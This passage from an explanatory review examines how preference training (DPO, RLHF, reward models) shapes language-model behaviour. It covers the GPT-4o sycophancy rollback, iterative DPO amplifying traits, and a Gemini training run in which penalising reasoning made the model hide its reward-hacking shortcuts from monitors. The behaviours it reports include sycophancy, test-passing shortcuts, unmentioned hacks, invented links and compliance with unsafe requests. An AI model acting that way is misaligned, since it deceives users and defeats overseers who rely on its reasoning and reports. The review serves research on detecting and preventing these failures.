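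Next, each feature in a pair gets +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Let $u_{i,m}$ be the average of these values over the features in cluster $m$ for pair $i$. The score for group $k$ is

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in k}\big[u_{i,m}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin k}\big[u_{i,m}\big]$$

A positive value means the labels favour the features more in this group than elsewhere. Subtracting the average elsewhere removes dataset-wide effects. For example, if chosen responses are longer, they will contain more of almost every feature.

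Because $\Delta$ is a difference between two averages, it can also be negative when the labels in a group favour a feature. If $u$ averages 0.1 inside a group and 0.3 outside it, $\Delta$ is −0.2, but the chosen responses in that group still contain more of the feature than the rejected ones. Finding a feature whose direction reverses requires looking at the two averages separately.

The search also covers over 400,000 combinations before filtering, so some large differences will arise by chance. Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and kept only the combinations whose effect had the same sign in both halves, but a combination with no real effect would pass this test half the time. They also ranked combinations by the smaller of the two halves' effects, which is a better safeguard.

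A second version of the method groups the pairs by features of the prompt instead. Between them, the two versions turned up several things that few developers would want to teach:

- complying with unsafe requests
- going along with the user's framing in speculative physics
- writing fan fiction on questionable themes
- adding web links, nearly always invented, to answers on sensitive subjects
- recognising which benchmark a test question comes from

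### Checking the predictions by training

Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its responses before and after. When they grouped the pairs by the content of the responses, the differences between chosen and rejected responses accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each cluster of features changed, compared with 58% when they grouped the pairs by prompt. Many of the prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself, so they don't show how well the predictions would hold for new kinds of prompt. In separate tests, the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO and showed more of the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, which confirmed the main warnings.

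The researchers then tried to block what they had found. When they subtracted a measure of the unwanted feature from the reward, models refused more harmful requests without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones. This result was fairly consistent across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also tried steering the model's internal activations towards refusal during training. This worked poorly on the chosen responses and better on the rejected ones, which included some of the refusals.

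Formatting was harder to change selectively, because interventions aimed at one habit, such as bold text, usually reduced tables, emojis and dashes too. Among the behaviours tied to particular prompts, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount, even with the best intervention. Removing the questionable fan fiction from the preference data did not stop DPO from making it more common. The researchers found many more examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model may already have learned the behaviour, and related preference pairs may have been enough to strengthen it.

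On a set of standard tests for general sycophancy, the fine-tuned model was already highly sycophantic, and DPO changed the rate only a little. A heavy penalty on sycophancy only brought the rate back to about its level before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic answers outside the physics prompts and concluded that the data contained too little signal to work with. Yet in Blank and colleagues' tests, DPO on the same dataset made Olmo 3 7B much more likely to abandon correct answers. The two groups used different models and tests, so their results don't contradict each other. But looking for recognisable examples can evidently miss an effect spread thinly over many pairs.

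### Asking people whether the inference is right

All these methods infer reasons from choices, but a single choice is consistent with many reasons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student cared about small classes rather than alphabetical order, but a Bradley-Terry model is fitted without this background knowledge and may attribute the choice to any difference between the options.

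In their method, a language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. The method then finds the direction in the preference model's vector space that corresponds to each dimension. Developers can restrict the preference model to those directions. They can also show people what the model has inferred from a choice and let them correct it. For example, someone who rejected a response because its advice on sustainability was off topic could delete the inference that they dislike sustainability.

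Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of choices that weren't used to fit it, and people's corrections improved them further. The method may be less useful for preference training, because the dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between chatbot responses, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Neither experiment included training a language model on the corrected preferences.

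### Changes that shouldn't matter

A sound reward model should rank two responses the same way after a change that doesn't affect their meaning or relative quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 28 changes to the questions in RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models. Some are plausible in ordinary use, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text or adding an empty phrase like "and true is true" five times.

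All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, whether they produced scores or chose between two responses. In many cases accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven scoring models, the one that ranked first on the original questions lost that place under 18 of the 28 changes.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model was relying partly on format to identify correct solutions.

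Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to resist such changes. For each response $y$ with a human rating $s$, they generated a paraphrase $\tilde y$ and minimised

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\, \big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde y)\big)^2$$

The second term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. Training with this term also made the reward model more robust to the other changes, although paraphrases were the only changes used in training. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of a reward model trained in the standard way.

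| Questions | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the penalty, helped less.

### Why ranking accuracy doesn't determine the policy

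The reward model with the penalty was less accurate than the standard one on every part of the original RewardBench, yet it selected better responses. Wu and colleagues ran best-of-N with each reward model, using 64 responses per prompt. A language model judge preferred the selections of the reward model with the penalty, with a win rate of up to 59%. A model fine-tuned on those selections also did better than one fine-tuned on the standard reward model's selections.

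Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the gap. For example, a policy might agree with a false belief 30% of the time, and two reward models might both score agreement above correction. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.1 would raise agreement to 32% and a gap of 2 would raise it to 76%, but a benchmark would count the same error for both reward models.

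The benchmark's pairs may also differ from the ones that matter in training. If a policy puts all its final answers in boxes, the reward model can't use format to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, so its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics questions is weak evidence of how well it would separate them.

Even the robustness tests miss exploitable changes that raise both responses' scores by the same amount. Wu and colleagues changed both responses in a pair in the same way and checked whether their ranking stayed the same. A reward model that added 2 points to any response in quotation marks would pass, because both scores would rise equally. During training, though, the policy could earn those points by putting every response in quotation marks. Wu and colleagues did find changes that barely affected accuracy but altered the scores drastically. Comparing each changed response's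 score with that of its original would test for this weakness.

Averages over a benchmark can also hide a consistent error. If 5% of the pairs compare a response that agrees with the user to one that corrects them, a reward model could get every one of those pairs wrong and still be 95% accurate. Movva and colleagues' two reward models were a similar case. They had almost the same scores on everything except safety, and only the safety questions showed that one of them had learned to favour harmful answers.

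## Models measured before and after preference training

Researchers can also train a policy and compare it with the model it started from. In the first large experiments with language models, people read both models' outputs and chose between them.

### Early results

Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers to compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. They preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model about 70% of the time. Labelers gave 45% of this larger model's summaries full marks for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

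Training on feedback had also made the summaries longer. Adjusting for length cut the larger model's win rate to about 65%, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model. The reward model probably encouraged longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

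Optimising too hard against an early reward model eventually made the summaries worse. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, became less useful as the models improved. Its rankings matched labelers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from supervised models, but only about 50% of pairs from feedback-trained models, no better than chance.

Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors to label InstructGPT's training data and judge the results. Other contractors, who had labelled no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Labellers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table gives results for the largest InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3. FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tasks written as instructions.

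| Opponent | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias. Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these declines.

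Most of these comparisons are with GPT-3, so they combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Only the third row of the table compares InstructGPT with the kind of model its reinforcement learning started from.

### What a win rate depends on

To compute a win rate, evaluators give the same $n$ prompts to a model and a baseline, and ask a judge which response is better each time:

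$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually ½ for a tie. The judge is now often a language model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes the procedure for Arena-Hard-Auto, the automatic version of the benchmark of difficult requests. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then rates the two responses on a five-point scale. It does this twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time.

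InstructGPT's win rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the opponent, and its win rate against one baseline doesn't determine its win rate against another. InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline 73.4% of the time, and T0 beat the same baseline 26.8% of the time. If preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry model, multiplying InstructGPT's odds of beating the baseline by the baseline's odds of beating T0 would give InstructGPT a win rate of about 88% against T0. It won 79% of direct comparisons. The same calculation gives 87% against FLAN, but InstructGPT won 78%. Noisy labels could cause these gaps, and so could labelers valuing different things in different pairings.

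Changing the baseline can also change which models rank highest. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked models on Arena-Hard-v2.0 against each of 22 baselines. With a poor baseline, the ranking agreed much less with human rankings. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst models, which evaluators commonly use as baselines, were both poor choices.

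A very strong baseline beats almost every model, so win rates against it differ little between weaker models. Suppose one model's Bradley-Terry score is 0.2 higher than another's. Against a baseline level with the weaker model, their win rates are 55% and 50%. Against a baseline 3 points better than the weaker model, they are 5.7% and 4.7%. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.2 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. The gap between the models is more than twice the standard error with the middling baseline, but only about equal to it with the strong one. Ouyang and colleagues chose their supervised model as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that standard benchmarks have too few prompts to separate closely matched models reliably.

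A judge's errors can reverse a ranking too. Suppose people prefer model A to the baseline 55% of the time and model B 50% of the time. The judge identifies 80% of A's wins but counts 20% of its losses as wins, so A's measured win rate is 53%. B writes longer answers, which this judge favours, so the judge identifies 90% of B's wins but counts 30% of its losses as wins. B's measured win rate is 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found distorted rankings of this kind when GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on. The paper proposes having people label a small sample, estimating the judge's error rates from it, and correcting the win rates.

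Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The win rates from that evaluation therefore measure slightly different preferences from those the reward model learned.

### Sycophancy from one checkpoint to the next

A win rate shows which model is preferred overall, but not which behaviours changed. Developers of open models often release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of training, so researchers can look for those changes by running the same test on each one.

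DPO made Olmo 3 7B more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, raising the rate from 12% to 32%. Blank and colleagues found that the increase persisted through the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the answer. That stage neither rewards nor penalises giving way to a user unless its tasks include such objections, so there is little reason to expect it to undo the change.

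The size of the increase depended on the data. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less sycophancy than training only on the pairs that contrast a large model's response with a small model's. Both runs used the same starting model and algorithm, so "DPO increases sycophancy" would be too general a conclusion.

Two studies from October 2026 use designs that rule out simpler explanations for such changes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints from five model families. Each model answers each multiple-choice question first alone, then with a user's suggestion in 40 different wordings. Each wording appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, making 81 prompts per question. Including right suggestions as well as wrong ones helps to separate deference to users from a loss of knowledge, because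 a model that has only become worse at the questions would not be expected to follow suggestions more often.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows models from pretraining onwards, partly by asking them for moral verdicts on short stories. It includes a checkpoint in these tests only if the model can already distinguish clear cases of right and wrong. For checkpoints added later, it also checks that the verdict moves away from an opinion when the prompt negates that opinion. Without such checks, a base model that merely repeats words from its prompt could look sycophantic.

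Preference training and reinforcement learning sometimes change a model's behaviour very little. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the production models, which had been through every stage of training. The two versions of each model behaved much alike on all the tests, which covered moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 prompts from real users. The team had not expected this and doesn't claim it holds for other model families.

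This result shows that later stages added little to what the model had learned in fine-tuning, but preferences may still have influenced Gemini substantially. Fine-tuning data can include answers written or selected by earlier models that had been through preference training, and imitating those answers would pass on some of the effects of the earlier comparisons. Averages can also stay similar when changes cancel out, such as more unsafe answers to one kind of request and fewer to another.

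### Confidence, length and variety

There is less evidence about how preference training changes the confidence a model expresses. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. When they told models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the versions trained with reinforcement learning tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often stated falsehoods confidently. Both observations suggest more caution, which was unhelpful on simple questions but useful for avoiding falsehoods. Neither shows how much of the change came from preferences, because the comparison was with GPT-3.

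Preference training can increase or decrease length. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries grew longer, but in a 2026 study of repeated DPO, the average sentence became much shorter within four rounds of training. The direction depends on how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones.

Preference training affected variety differently across studies. With two samples per prompt, the diversity bonus cancelled out, so reinforcement learning made Gao and colleagues' model give fewer distinct answers. In the repeated DPO study, output became less predictable at first, and variety collapsed only in the runs where the text broke down.

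### Training on the previous model's answers

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's traits grow stronger when each new version is trained on the previous version's output. The researchers first trained models to show a trait, such as superstitious optimism ("lucky") or a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). They then repeatedly generated responses and trained on them. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

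Traits usually held steady or faded when each cycle fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the previous version's answers. With free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. The few cases of amplification with chat answers were hard to reproduce. The researchers took one run that had amplified a trait and repeated it ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seed, and none of the repeats amplified the trait.

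DPO, by contrast, could strengthen traits over successive cycles. In each cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. When training continued from the latest model, the "lucky" and "bliss" traits grew stronger under a wide range of settings and sometimes became extreme. The traits mostly persisted or faded when each cycle restarted from the original model.

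The formula for DPO's best policy helps explain the difference. Let $M_0$ be the original model and $M_j$ the model after cycle $j$. If training continues from the latest model, which also serves as the reference model, the exact optimum satisfies

$$\log \frac{M_j(y)}{M_0(y)} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right) \log \frac{M_{j-1}(y)}{M_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

If each cycle restarts from $M_0$, the factor is $1/\beta$ instead. At $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values in the study, the factor is 11 for continued training and 10 for restarted training, so exact optimisation would amplify the trait in both cases. The restarted runs mostly didn't amplify it, which suggests that each cycle stopped far short of the optimum. A short training run can change a model only by a limited amount, and restarting discards that change instead of adding to it. The one restarted setup that did amplify a trait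 fits this explanation, because it combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never fell. Even then, the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

Amplification usually made the text worse. After imitation, one "lucky" model answered almost entirely in emojis. DPO did less damage. The automatic judge still rated most of the "lucky" models trained this way as coherent, but some "bliss" answers became strings of short, repetitive sentences. Roe and colleagues consider repeated DPO the most worrying case because a trait can grow while the model still seems to work.

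The experiment leaves out most of what happens in a real product. It built in a preference for the newest model, whereas real users might object as a trait became extreme. The models and datasets were small, and each trait's score came from only 12 questions. Roe and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could grow in the same way if users reward it, but the DPO experiments didn't include sycophancy.

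### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because of sycophancy. It had begun releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

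In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a more detailed explanation on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

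A thumbs-up rates one response, and the user usually hasn't seen the alternatives. Someone who approves of an answer that confirms a mistake may never have seen the correction the model could have given. The rater also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect shared mistakes to have the strongest effect in this situation. Reinforcement learning then turns these separate ratings into a comparison between responses.

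OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually. Changes that are harmless individually can still combine badly. Suppose correcting a false belief earns 0.5 more reward than agreeing with it, and two changes each add 0.3 to the reward for agreeing. Either change alone leaves corrections ahead by 0.2, but both together put agreement ahead by 0.1. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, training lowers agreement to 21% with neither change and to 26% with one, but raises it to 32% with both.

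OpenAI's tests before release missed the update's sycophancy, which none of them measured. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI says its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and it had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, that bias raises both the training reward and the test result. A test that compared the model's answers with known facts, as the checkpoint studies do, would not have depended on user ratings.

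OpenAI did not establish which change caused the problem. Its "early assessment" was that the changes "may have played a part" when combined. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. User feedback is a plausible cause, and the theory predicts the direction of its effect. But neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so they don't show how much sycophancy would have remained without the feedback. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

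### Training on the model's reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case with a better comparison, a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to detect reward hacking, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. Terms related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning, which might have looked like an improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

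These figures show that the model discussed its shortcuts less without taking fewer of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall is a poor measure of how many shortcuts the model still disclosed because it is a fall in a count of words, and a model can mention a shortcut in fewer or different words.

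Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can favour responses that use the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose two responses to a problem use the same shortcut and pass the same tests, but only one discusses the shortcut in its reasoning. If the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, both responses receive the same amount. If discussing the shortcut is penalised, the response that doesn't mention it receives more, so training makes it more likely relative to the other. The penalty discourages the shortcut itself only if it also applies to shortcuts the reasoning doesn't mention, or if the model can find an honest solution that scores as well.

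Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning from the reward's input, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the affected run, since otherwise they should have fallen in both. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

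### What else changes between two checkpoints

Most before-and-after comparisons have no such second run. Preference training introduces new prompts, responses, labels and an algorithm at once, and any of them can change behaviour. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, imitation alone was enough to make a model trained on answers with nine bold sections write far more than nine. If its developers had used those answers in a preference stage, anyone comparing the model only before and after that stage would have attributed the whole increase to the preferences.

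*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* notes that Olmo 3's instruct model started from a checkpoint already fine-tuned to reason at length, rather than directly from the base model. Comparing the base model with the finished instruct model therefore includes the effects of reasoning data. A fairer test of DPO compares the checkpoints immediately before and after it.

The test may have to change between checkpoints. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. For base models, it puts five worked examples before each question, which makes the prompts about five times as long. Base models often need such examples to answer in the right format, but they can also affect how readily a model follows a user's suggestion.

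Missing data makes it harder to trace a change to its source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also scores the training data from each stage by how strongly it points towards sycophancy in the model's internal activations. It leaves out the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 because the developers released the prompts and rewards but not the responses. Without the responses, researchers can't check which answers the updates made more likely, or what other answers were in the same group. For closed models such as GPT-4o, outsiders have neither the data nor the intermediate checkpoints.

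Researchers can separate these causes by branching several runs from one checkpoint and changing one thing in each. Training a model to imitate the chosen responses tests the effect of the text without the comparison. Swapping the labels reverses the preference without changing the prompts or responses. Blank and colleagues used this method to lower one model's rate of giving way from 35% to 0.6%. To test a reward signal such as thumbs-up ratings, developers could repeat the run without it, keeping the other signals and the strength of the KL penalty fixed. They would need several runs of each kind, because the random seed alone can determine whether a trait grows, as Roe and colleagues found when they tried to repeat their own results.
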